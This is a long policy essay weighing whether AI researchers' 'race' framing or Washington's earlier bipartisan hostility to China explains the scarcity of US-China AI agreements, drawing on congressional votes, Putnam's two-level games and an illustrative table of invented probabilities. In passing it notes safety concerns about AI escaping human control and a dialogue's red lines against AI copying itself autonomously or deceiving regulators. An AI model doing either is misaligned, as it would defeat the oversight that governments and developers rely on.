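# Washington's bipartisan hostility to China and its effect on AI agreements

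## The claim, and what it means for a framing to carry causal weight

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, but their governments have agreed on very little about its dangers. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement of concern from a 2023 summit in Britain. In 2024 both supported a United Nations resolution on AI, their officials held talks in Geneva, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) treats steps like these as signs that the two countries can cooperate while they compete. Official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). In September 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi agreed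 on a line of communication for AI incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue, a channel for discussing the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was still unclear what would count as an incident.

That list is short and starts late. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that AI became a topic for a meeting between Biden and Xi only in 2023. Nothing on the list legally binds either government.

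Some observers blame the people who build and study AI for the weakness of international AI agreements. On their account, researchers and companies spent years describing AI as a contest that either the United States or China will win. This race framing made any limit on American AI look like a gift to Beijing, so officials had little reason to seek limits and some reason to fear them. International meetings could then produce only what *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls "toothless statements of principle".

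The reply is that Washington had turned against dealing with Beijing before most politicians gave AI much thought. Until about 2017, the dominant US policy was engagement, which meant expanding trade, dialogue and exchange with China. It was replaced by strategic competition, the official name for treating China as the main long-term rival of the United States. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that both parties have used that language ever since. By this argument, disputes over trade, technology and Taiwan had already made both parties hawkish, meaning that they preferred pressure, restriction and deterrence to negotiation, so agreements on AI would have been scarce whatever researchers said.

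The two camps could accept all the same facts and still disagree, because they are arguing about what would have happened if Beijing and the quarrels over trade and Taiwan had been the same but nobody had talked of an AI race. Critics of the race framing could be making an ambitious claim, that without it the two governments would by now have a binding agreement, or a modest one, that it only delayed the talks or left them with less substance. The evidence could easily support the modest claim and refute the ambitious one. Neither claim settles who deserves blame, since a person can be at fault for spreading a bad idea that changed nothing.

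### Who described AI as a race

"AI researchers" is a poor label for the people accused because it covers at least four groups, which have different jobs and say different things about China.

Safety researchers study how AI systems might fail, help people do harm or escape human control, and many of them oppose racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the view that powerful nations serve their own interest by building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) before their competitors. They think a race would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, and think that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would achieve most of the benefits expected from racing. Scientists from the United States and China have also met at the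 International Dialogues on AI Safety. One of their joint statements named "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves autonomously or deceiving regulators.

Policy institutes write for officials, and their staff sometimes become officials. People in this group often worry about both AI and China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk, funded both the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and people from these circles went on to work on the Biden administration's chip policy.

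Company leaders have the clearest financial interest in the framing. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project"; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But company leaders who share the framing use it to support opposing policies. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues for tight export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods such as advanced chips to listed buyers or countries. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling them.

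Defence advisers and contractors speak to the Pentagon and the committees that fund it. The best-known example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. Its 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

The critics are not always careful about which group they mean. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats this conclusion, which identifies the actors by country rather than profession. A longer passage by Ó hÉigeartaigh in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) is more specific, saying that many prominent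 promoters stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation and that the race that does exist is mainly between American companies. This criticism applies far more to executives and investors than to people who study accidents. The Transformer article makes a similar case, but it draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

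### Race framing and risk framing

The groups differ partly because they use two descriptions of AI that point to opposite policies. Risk framing presents advanced AI as a danger to everyone, for example through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. If that is right, it makes sense to slow down together. Race framing makes slowing down look like surrender. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, describes these as the two competing narratives of the past four years of AI policy and says that many of the big players want to believe both at once.

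The Internet Governance Project's main example is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI development. Such an effort would need China's participation. The group links Anthropic to the letter, notes that Anthropic also wants to deny China advanced chips, and calls the combination incoherent. That is too harsh, because a government could restrict chips to bargain from a stronger position. Amodei has described something close to this, in which a coalition of democracies pulls ahead and then offers other countries a share of AI's benefits on political conditions. The plan may be unwise, but it is coherent. Its weak point is that Beijing would have to believe the offer after years of threats.

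Race framing and risk framing also share the premise that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Washington policy circles took up the idea of decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead so great that its holder could dominate all rivals. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the resulting strategy, in which the United States must accelerate as fast as it can and deny China as much as it can, on the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently. An official who hears that superintelligence is near and could overwhelm humanity may conclude that both countries should stop, or that America should get there first. A safety researcher who never mentioned China could therefore have strengthened race framing by accident.

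There is also evidence for the other direction. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 summit to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. By then, American tech leaders were saying that avoiding the worst outcomes from rogue AI depends on some cooperation with China, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). So AI researchers' influence may have helped agreements at some times and hindered them at others.

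Race framing can securitize an issue, which is political scientists' term for presenting it as a security threat, so that exceptional measures seem justified and ordinary bargaining does not. He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications that discuss an "AI cold war", along with policy documents, and concluded that securitization largely drives use of the phrase. They distinguish it from milder talk of "competition" or a "race". Countries that compete over market share can trade concessions, but a country that faces an enemy looks for defences. He and Heeks also report the case for treating AI as a security matter, which is that most AI has both civilian and military uses, software crosses borders easily, and armed forces are investing heavily in AI. Many of the writers they reviewed say that cold-war talk damages cooperation, but the review surveys arguments and does not measure the damage.

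### How Washington can stop an agreement

How far hawkishness could block an agreement depends on the kind of agreement. A treaty binds countries under international law, and a US president can ratify one only after two-thirds of the senators present vote for it. If all 100 vote, 34 can stop it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton had signed three years earlier.

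A statute is an ordinary law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each house pass over a veto. It binds Americans and American agencies but not Beijing, though two countries could pass matching laws. Congress can also use a statute to forbid cooperation, or can refuse to fund it. The standard example is the Wolf Amendment, which since 2011 has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance. A president who wants to cooperate cannot proceed if the agency that would do the work may not spend money on it.

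A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. A president can make one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can drop it. The agreement on nuclear decisions and the Super Intelligence Dialogue are political commitments. Presidents can also sign executive agreements, which may bind the country internationally without Senate approval, but both kinds are harder to carry out if they need money or a change in the law.

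Congress can obstruct a political commitment mainly by making it damaging for the president. Members can attack a president as weak on China, hold hearings, delay nominees and introduce bills on related subjects. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, members of both parties see electoral gain in hawkish proposals on China, although the narrow Republican majority in the House limited what became law in 2025. The *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* from ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US–China relations, counts ten bills on Taiwan in the first five months of 2026 and links their timing to Trump's trip to Beijing. This pressure makes an agreement harder but does not forbid it. Hostility in Congress therefore explains the lack of a treaty well, but is a weaker explanation for the lack of modest promises, which a president could have made at any time.

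Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) gives the standard account of this kind of bargaining. A negotiator plays two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home who must accept the result. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home the "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. Hawkishness in Congress shrinks the American win-set on every subject, and race framing shrinks it further for AI by removing any deal that slows American companies. Putnam also argued that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that Congress would never accept more. Pressure from Congress might therefore improve the terms of an AI agreement, as long as the two win-sets still overlap.

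One scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) shows how small the overlap could get. An American company builds AI able to do almost all remote work, and Beijing threatens war because it fears that the United States will use the AI to race further ahead. The two governments then agree to slow down, with inspections aimed mostly at the American side because it holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. It is hard to imagine 67 senators voting for that, even without a decade of talk about an AI race.

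Beijing also has a domestic audience, which hears what Washington says. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out, and heard a Chinese participant say that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark at one meeting, reported by Transformer, but it suggests how race framing could matter even if every vote in Congress were already lost: it could narrow the range of agreements that could win domestic support in China.

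Three other explanations compete with hawkishness and race framing. The first is Beijing's own reluctance. Thorbecke quotes a social media account tied to Chinese state television warning that safety talks might be another attempt at containment. The second is the difficulty of verification. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is not rational for either side without it. The third, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is that no single institution within the governments is clearly responsible for the problem. These explanations overlap with hawkishness. For example, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Virginia think tank, argues that China habitually takes the benefits of trade agreements and dodges the obligations, and someone who believes that will be hawkish because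 verification is hard.

### What it would take for the framing to matter

The independent causal weight of race framing is how much the outcome would have differed without it if everything else had stayed the same. This definition is hard to apply because the answer depends on what "everything else" was.

An example illustrates the problem, using invented numbers for the chance that the two governments reach a serious agreement on AI risk.

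| | Race framing present | Race framing absent |
|---|---|---|
| Washington hawkish on China | 2% | 5% |
| Washington not hawkish on China | 20% | 50% |

Suppose that removing race framing would raise the chance of an AI agreement from 2% to 5% if Washington is hawkish on China, and from 20% to 50% if it is not. The gain is 3 points in the first case and 30 in the second, so the framing matters ten times as much when Washington is not hawkish, even though the rhetoric about AI is the same in both cases. People who disagree about whether race framing "mattered" may be making different assumptions about how hawkish Washington is.

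The effect can also look large or small depending on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. In both rows, removing the framing multiplies the chance of an agreement by 2.5. Using the same row of the table, a critic of the AI companies can say that their rhetoric cut the chance by more than half, and a defender can say that it lowered it by 3 points. If the figures were chances per year, the gap would also widen over time. Over ten years, a steady 2% gives about an 18% chance of at least one agreement, and a steady 5% gives about 40%.

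We also can't use the table to divide the blame between the two causes. Removing only the framing gains 3 points and removing only the hawkishness gains 18, a total of 21, but removing both gains 48. The other 27 points appear only when both causes are removed, and there is no fact about which cause they belong to.

Overdetermination is the extreme case, in which several causes were each enough to produce the outcome, so removing one changes nothing. If hawkishness and race framing would each have reduced the chance of an agreement to zero on its own, then each has an independent causal weight of zero as long as the other is present, even though together they account for the whole reduction. A defender of the AI companies who shows that agreements would have failed without the race framing has not shown that the framing was harmless, since it may have been enough to block them by itself.

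An enabling condition, by contrast, is something another cause needs in order to work, but it does not bring about the outcome by itself. Hawkishness may be an enabling condition for race framing. Sacks told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If Washington had had no quarrel with Beijing, warnings about Chinese AI would have won far fewer contracts and exemptions, and executives would presumably have tried another argument.

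The table leaves out two further complications, which would change the estimate in opposite directions. First, race framing may itself have kept Washington hawkish. Suppose, again for illustration, that hawkishness would have had a one-in-ten chance of fading without the framing. The chance of an agreement without the framing is then 0.9 × 5% plus 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. Removing the framing now raises the chance of an agreement by 7.5 points instead of 3, and most of that gain comes from the framing's effect on politics in general.

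The other complication is that some speakers can substitute for others. The right-hand column describes a world in which nobody calls AI a race. The accusation against researchers depends on a narrower change, in which only safety researchers, or only company leaders, keep quiet. If defence contractors and senators would have said the same things a year later, the researchers' silence would leave the world in the left-hand column. A framing can therefore have a large independent causal effect even when any one group of speakers has almost none.

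### How to tell

No one can rerun the past decade, so the evidence has to come from less direct tests, and each of them can mislead.

The simplest test is timing, since a cause cannot come after its effect. By published accounts, Washington's hostility to China and the AI race framing emerged at almost the same time. The US National Security Strategy named China a strategic competitor in 2017, and the same year China's national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set off the first American fears of losing an AI race. Timing is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether Washington's disputes with China over Taiwan and trade came before AGI-centred race framing, which spread mostly after ChatGPT. A framing that arrived later can still carry causal weight if it keeps in place a policy that would otherwise have softened.

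One test is to compare AI with fields where Washington is just as hawkish but AI researchers have no part, such as space or public health. If cooperation with China declined there too, hawkishness was enough to cause the decline without Silicon Valley's help. But the fields differ in other ways, including military value and how easily each side can check on the other, and each has its own lobbyists.

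Tracing means studying a single decision through who drafted it, what they had read, and what reasons they gave in private. It can show whether an argument reached the people who decided. It is weaker at showing whether they would have decided differently without it, because officials also use whatever reason will sell a choice they have already made. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that their background conversations with Biden's senior officials always came back to China, and that the aim of every move on AI was to stay ahead. This is good evidence that officials believed they were in a race, but it doesn't show who persuaded them or whether they needed persuading.

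The most informative cases are those in which one cause changed and the other did not. The 2026 summits are an imperfect example. Trump was willing to deal with Xi but kept saying that beating China is what matters most in AI, so the White House moved partway from the top row of the table to the bottom and stayed in the left-hand column. A modest agreement followed. But Congress did not move with the president, and public alarm about AI was growing in the same months, so Trump's willingness to deal was not the only thing that changed.

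## The view that hostility to Beijing came first

According to this view, before most members of Congress had an opinion about AI, quarrels over hacking, disputed islands, factory jobs, Taiwan and the COVID-19 pandemic had already convinced both parties that China's leaders do not keep their promises. An AI agreement would depend on China's leaders keeping their promises, so it would have met the same distrust.

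The argument rests on a sequence of events, and it would fail if fear of Chinese AI had driven those events from the start. Testing it means identifying the grievance at each step and checking whether the people who acted on it mentioned AI.

### Doubts under Obama

Congress last voted decisively for engagement in 2000, when it granted China permanent normal trade relations, meaning the same low tariffs that most other countries received. The House approved the measure 237 to 197 and the Senate 83 to 15. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of global trade, the following year.

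Politicians had long criticized China, with little effect on policy. deLisle and Goldstein (2021), in *Rivalry and Security in a New Era for US-China Relations*, point out that Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush all promised as candidates to stand up to Beijing and softened once in office. Few voters cared, and much of American business wanted good relations, so breaking the promise did them little political harm. Bush's advisers arrived in 2001 planning a harder line, but the September 11 attacks, and later the financial crisis, gave Washington reasons to want China's help.

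By Barack Obama's second term those reasons had faded and the grievances had piled up. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In 2015 hackers whom officials linked to China stole records on more than 21 million people from the federal personnel office. When Obama and Xi met that September, they agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own firms. Xi also said that China did not intend to militarize the islands it was building in the South China Sea, but the construction continued. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against China's claims there, and Beijing rejected the ruling.

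The economic complaint centred on Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that Beijing published in 2015. It aimed to raise the Chinese share of core components and materials in key industries to 70% within ten years. American companies already complained that they had to hand over technology in return for access to the Chinese market, and they saw the plan as a scheme to replace them. The Obama administration examined Chinese purchases of American technology companies more strictly. It also promoted the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact that left China out, as part of a contest over who would write the rules of the world economy.

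AI played little part in this. Made in China 2025 covered ten sectors, including robotics and aircraft but not AI. In its October 2016 research plan for AI, the administration noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and gave this as a reason for more federal research.

*From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) argues that a sharp break was coming whoever won the 2016 election, because the assumptions behind engagement no longer matched what officials saw every day. deLisle and Goldstein describe a bipartisan consensus for tougher policies that had formed by the middle of the decade. This consensus among experts did not yet amount to a majority for action in Congress. The Democrat Ben Cardin and the Republican Marco Rubio proposed sanctions on Chinese firms that took part in the island-building, but their bill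 did not pass.

### The verdict on engagement

Donald Trump's first administration made the break with earlier policy official in December 2017. Its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) called China and Russia "revisionist powers". It argued that American policy had assumed for two decades that trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners, and that "for the most part, this premise turned out to be false". Its charges against China included the theft of intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, a military build-up, forced technology transfer and the export of authoritarian methods.

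The 2017 National Security Strategy gives AI a minor role. It lists AI last among eight technologies in which America must keep its edge, after gene editing and nanotechnology, and notes that the field is moving fast. Elsewhere it describes AI as a tool of repression that Beijing combines with personal data to rate its citizens' loyalty. Neither passage mentions a single decisive contest over AI, although China's State Council had published its plan to lead the world in AI five months earlier.

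The strategy also leaves more room for agreements than its reputation suggests. In it, the administration said it was ready to cooperate with China and Russia "from a position of strength" where interests overlapped, and was willing to consider new arms control if it was verifiable. Those passages may have been boilerplate, but they count against reading the document as proof that Washington had ruled out deals. Many people now set the same condition of verification for AI agreements.

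*The China Reckoning* (Campbell and Ratner, 2018), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, made a case similar to a Republican president's strategy, so it became harder to call that strategy a partisan swing. Kurt Campbell had run Asia policy at Obama's State Department, and Ely Ratner had advised Vice President Joe Biden. They argued that administrations of both parties had overrated America's power to shape China: economic liberalization had not brought political openness, and Beijing had not accepted an American-led order in Asia. Ratner said on *Jaw-Jaw*, a War on the Rocks podcast, that the gap between what people had expected of China and what they were seeing had grown very large, at home and abroad. Both men later held senior posts under Biden, Campbell at the White House and the State Department and Ratner at the Pentagon. An essay in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) called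 the mood "Who Lost China? 2.0", after the recriminations that followed the communist victory in 1949. The US Trade Representative had just told Congress that America "erred" in supporting China's entry into the WTO.

Specialists immediately disputed Campbell and Ratner's verdict. J. Stapleton Roy, in *Engagement Works* (2018), drew on his time as ambassador in Beijing to argue that presidents talked about changing China but pursued ordinary interests, above all an advantage over the Soviet Union. Thomas Christensen and Patricia Kim pointed out that Campbell and Ratner mostly recommended what every administration since Richard Nixon's had tried to do. Aaron Friedberg, a former adviser to Vice President Dick Cheney, criticised the essay from the other side, complaining that it overlooked the sceptics who had warned about China for years.

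The fullest rebuttal came from the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2019). He compared China's record with a list Clinton drew up in 1997 of the areas in which engagement would bring China into international arrangements: security partnerships, open trade, arms control, action against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston judged that China had moved in the hoped-for direction in every area except human rights, where officials had never expected much and had applied little pressure. Clinton's officials had also said repeatedly that trade alone would not bring democracy.

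Johnston may well be right about the history, but the causal claim depends only on what lawmakers believed. The history does matter to whether they should have applied that belief to AI. If Beijing became a more reliable partner in arms control while becoming more repressive at home, then the failure of hopes for a freer China is little evidence that it would break a narrow technical agreement. The evidence on arms control is mixed. According to *From Engagement to Rivalry*, China promised in a 1985 nuclear deal to build a system for controlling sensitive exports, but had not built it more than 30 years later.

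The reply most useful to the hostility-first view in *Did America Get China Wrong?* is by Wang Jisi, who heads an international studies institute at Peking University. Wang (2018) saw American security hawks alarmed by China's military converging with liberals dismayed by its repression. He thought the resulting tension might last longer than the crises of 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. Those crises passed because some part of each American party still wanted good relations with China, but by 2018 each party had its own reason not to.

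The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, had copies of *The China Reckoning* and the published replies to it in its files. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained the files under freedom of information law. The commission's 2021 report became a landmark in framing AI as a race. The files show that the commission had the general argument about China available when it formed its views on AI, though they do not prove that the articles influenced anyone.

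### Tariffs, investment and Taiwan in 2018

In August 2017 the Trump administration opened an investigation of China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against unfair foreign practices without a vote in Congress. In March 2018 the investigators found that Beijing forced American companies to transfer technology and license it on unfair terms, directed purchases of American firms and hacked others. Tariffs began that July, and by the end of September they covered about half of what the United States bought from China. The administration aimed the first round at industries favoured by the Made in China 2025 plan, giving aerospace, robotics, new materials and cars as examples. The complaint was mainly about technology in general, not AI in particular, and the president was at least as concerned about the trade deficit.

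AI played a clearer part in two laws that Congress attached to the annual defence act that August. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can stop foreign takeovers on security grounds, examine smaller foreign stakes that give access to sensitive technology. The Export Control Reform Act gave export controls a permanent legal basis, on which the chip rules later relied, and ordered the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies to protect. Officials had been considering limits on Chinese investment in American AI companies since at least June 2017, a month before Beijing published its AI plan. When the Commerce Department asked for public comment on emerging technologies in November 2018, AI was one of 14 categories, along with biotechnology, quantum computing and hypersonics. The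 defence act also created the commission on AI and restricted federal purchases from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE.

The two stories overlap from the middle of 2017, and much of the legislation came after China's AI plan, but this doesn't show that the laws depended on AI. The investment law grew out of worries about Chinese purchases across many industries, and the House passed a version of it as a standalone bill by 400 votes to 2. Removing AI, one category out of 14, seems unlikely to have changed that result.

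Robert Sutter, a professor at George Washington University, wrote in the Pacific Forum's *Washington's "Whole-of-government" Pushback Against Chinese Challenges* (2019) that Congress had usually held presidents back from abrupt moves on China. In 2018, he wrote, it instead "led the charge" while the administration, divided over trade and distracted by North Korea, was still undecided. He also observed that the public did not yet share Washington's sense of urgency.

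The Taiwan Travel Act, which Trump signed in March 2018, encouraged visits between American and Taiwanese officials of every rank. Earlier administrations had limited such visits out of respect for Beijing's claim to the island. The House passed the act by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent, so no member had to go on record. The grievance was Beijing's growing pressure on a democracy that many members admired and that Congress had defended since it passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, and it had nothing to do with technology.

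### From the pandemic to the balloon

The two governments made one large agreement in this period, the "Phase One" trade deal of January 2020. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years and to protect intellectual property better, but its purchases fell far short. By then the two countries were blaming each other over the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans accused Beijing of hiding the outbreak and discovered how much of their medical equipment came from Chinese factories. In Pew Research Center polls, 47% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China in 2018, 60% in 2019 and 73% by July 2020, so opinion had soured considerably before the virus appeared.

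That grievance had nothing to do with AI, but of all the complaints on the list it has the closest parallel in AI risk. An agreement to report AI accidents depends on each government admitting quickly and honestly that something has gone wrong, and critics of Beijing believed it had just failed to do that.

Biden's change of tone shows how much Washington's attitude to China had hardened. Campaigning in Iowa in 2019, he scoffed at the idea that China would "eat our lunch". In February 2021, after his first call with Xi as president, he warned lawmakers that China would do so if America did not get moving, as The Washington Times (2021) recalled. He kept Trump's tariffs, though his officials debated lifting some of them in 2022 to bring down prices. They put the decision off after China held military exercises around Taiwan. In 2024 Biden raised several tariffs, including those on electric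 cars, citing Chinese subsidies.

Beijing held those exercises in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022. The White House had indicated that the military thought the trip was badly timed. Pelosi, who had criticized Beijing's human rights record since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, presented the visit as support for a democracy under threat, and 26 Republican senators publicly backed her. Beijing also suspended several sets of official talks. Pelosi did not cite AI as a reason for the trip, though she did meet the head of the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

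On January 10, 2023, the House voted 365 to 65 to create a Select Committee to examine America's rivalry with China's ruling party, according to the Congressional Record. Taiwan News reported that 146 Democrats voted yes and that all the opponents were Democrats. Roll Call's *House finds bipartisan agreement on a China-focused committee* (2023) described a remit that ran from trade and defence to human rights.

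The speeches printed in the Congressional Record's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States* (2023) were given when ChatGPT was six weeks old, so they are a good sample of what members held against China just before AI became a national obsession. Tom Cole, who opened for the Republicans, listed the pandemic cover-up, dependence on Chinese supplies of chips and medicines, stolen intellectual property, propaganda in universities, spying, TikTok, loans that trap poor countries, the South China Sea and Taiwan. Mike Gallagher, the incoming chairman, added fentanyl and the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Andy Barr wanted sanctions on Chinese military and surveillance companies. The new Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, worried about falling behind China and declared a "bipartisan consensus that the era of trusting Communist China is over". None of the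 four mentioned AI, and neither did Bill Foster, a Democrat and former research physicist, who defended the old policy as a reasonable attempt to help China become a free country and said it was now time to respond to its return to autocracy.

Three weeks later a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States as millions watched on television. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, called off a trip to Beijing that was meant to steady relations. A fighter jet shot the balloon down on February 4, and the House voted 419 to 0 to condemn China.

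The votes in this period, with the 2000 trade vote for comparison, were as follows.

| Date | Measure | House | Senate | Main grievance | AI in the stated reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Permanent normal trade relations | 237–197 | 83–15 | None (engagement) | No |
| Early 2018 | Taiwan Travel Act | Voice vote | Unanimous consent | Pressure on Taiwan | No |
| Mid-2018 | Defence act with the investment and export control laws | 359–54 | 87–10 | Loss of technology | Yes, as one of many technologies |
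| Nov 2019 | Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act | 417–1 | Unanimous consent | Repression | No |
| June 2021 | US Innovation and Competition Act | Not taken up | 68–32 | Falling behind in science and chips | Yes, on a list of priority fields |
| Dec 2021 | Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | 428–1 on its first version | Unanimous consent | Forced labour | No |
| Jan 2023 | Select Committee | 365–65 | Not needed | Many | Not in the leading speeches |
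| Feb 2023 | Condemnation of the balloon | 419–0 | Not needed | Spying | No |

The 2018 defence act also funded the armed forces, so its vote totals exaggerate support for the China provisions. The table also includes only measures that passed. The pattern still favours the view that hostility came first. The most lopsided votes were on Hong Kong, forced labour and the balloon, issues unrelated to AI, and the narrowest vote after 2000 was on a bill that would have funded AI research. According to The Washington Times, the Republican senators who opposed that bill thought it too weak on China.

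### How hostility sustains itself

Washington's hostility to China has lasted partly because Beijing repeatedly gave Washington new grievances, and partly because changes in Washington made a hard line easier to maintain than to abandon.

Being soft on Beijing has become politically riskier. Reagan, Clinton and Bush could drop their campaign promises because hardly anyone would punish them for it, but Biden could not easily do the same. Christian Whiton of the Center for the National Interest, a conservative think tank, told The Washington Times that Biden's team could not "pretend that Trump didn't happen when it comes to China". Whiton thought voters had forced both parties to toughen up. That fits badly with Sutter's observation that in 2019 Washington was well ahead of public opinion. More likely, politicians and officials moved first, the public followed during the pandemic, and politicians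 then found they could not safely move back.

Bipartisan hostility to China limited dissent in the debate on the Select Committee. Members could object to the tone of the policy at modest political risk, but its direction was no longer in dispute. Jim McGovern, who led for the Democrats, feared that the committee would spread conspiracy theories and encourage hatred of Asian Americans, but he voted for it. Mark Takano voted against it, but he accepted that Congress needed a government-wide response to "intensifying great power competition" and asked whether existing committees could do the work instead. Neither man argued for better relations with Beijing.

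Institutions make the stance last. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cannot write laws. It may only study how far China's ruling party has advanced in economics, technology and security, along with "its competition with the United States", and recommend policy. Its staff will naturally look for competition and treat a new subject such as AI as part of it. The committee's *Rules of the Select Committee* record that the House gave it until the end of 2024 to file its reports, then re-established it in the next Congress. The defence act has a similar effect because Congress passes one every year, and it is the obvious place for any China provision that could not pass alone.

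Meanwhile, people who might have argued against the hostility lost their jobs or their reasons to object. Sutter pointed out that officials who ran joint programmes with China used to warn that tough measures would put those programmes at risk. As the programmes shrank, fewer officials had one to protect. He added that the former supporters of engagement were on the defensive.

Beijing's reactions then reinforced American hostility. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?*, a 2018 exchange among China specialists, warned that an American attempt at containment would prove Chinese hawks right, and that their response would then prove American hawks right. In a small example from 2022, the White House was considering lower tariffs on Chinese goods but dropped the idea after Pelosi visited Taipei and China responded with ships and missiles.

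None of this was certain to last. *From Engagement to Rivalry* said the shift in 2018 had "not been locked in either bureaucratically or politically", and Sutter's list of things that could still upset it began with the possibility that Trump would accommodate Beijing. The machinery constrains a president much less than it constrains a member of Congress.

### Whether it would have blocked an AI agreement

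All this shows that hostility to China could grow without AI arguments, but not that hostility alone would have been enough to stop an agreement on AI.

Several speakers in the Select Committee debate compared the rivalry with China to the Cold War. Barr praised the presidents from Harry Truman to George H. W. Bush for their resolve against communism, and Ami Bera, a Democrat, admired a strategy that did not change with every election. But during those decades the Senate also approved arms control treaties with Moscow. It approved the treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963 by 80 votes to 19, the treaty limiting missile defences in 1972 by 88 to 2, and the treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1988 by 93 to 5. Senators did not trust Moscow, but they voted for the treaties because they feared nuclear war and, for the most part, expected to be able to detect cheating. The Phase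 One deal is a smaller example of agreement despite hostility, since Trump signed it with Beijing while he was punishing China over trade.

Defenders of the hostility-first view can answer that an AI agreement lacks two advantages that nuclear arms agreements had, a simple way to verify compliance and a danger that frightened both sides. Satellites could count missile silos, but nobody has an equally simple way to check what software a rival is training. That is a fair answer, but it makes verification the main obstacle instead of hostility. As for the second advantage, descriptions of AI can affect whether people see it as a shared danger. Senators treated nuclear testing as a shared danger and steel as a matter of competition. If they came to see AI as more like steel, hostility alone cannot explain why, and race framing is an obvious candidate.

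The grievances also differ in how readily they apply to AI agreements. Suspicion about cyber theft carries over almost directly, because the 2015 hacking agreement, like many proposed AI agreements, was a promise about conduct that outsiders can barely see. The quarrel over Covid-19 carries over to any scheme for reporting accidents. Complaints about the WTO apply by analogy, as in the National Institute for Public Policy's argument that Beijing takes the benefits of agreements and avoids the obligations. That argument applies the hostility-first view directly to AI, as does Jake Wagman's title, which includes the words "will never trust each other on AI". Yet Wagman's reasoning depends on the lack of verification, which could be a problem between friendly governments too. Taiwan and human rights have little bearing on whether an AI agreement would work, but they can still prevent one by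 leading Beijing to walk out of talks or making any handshake with Xi embarrassing.

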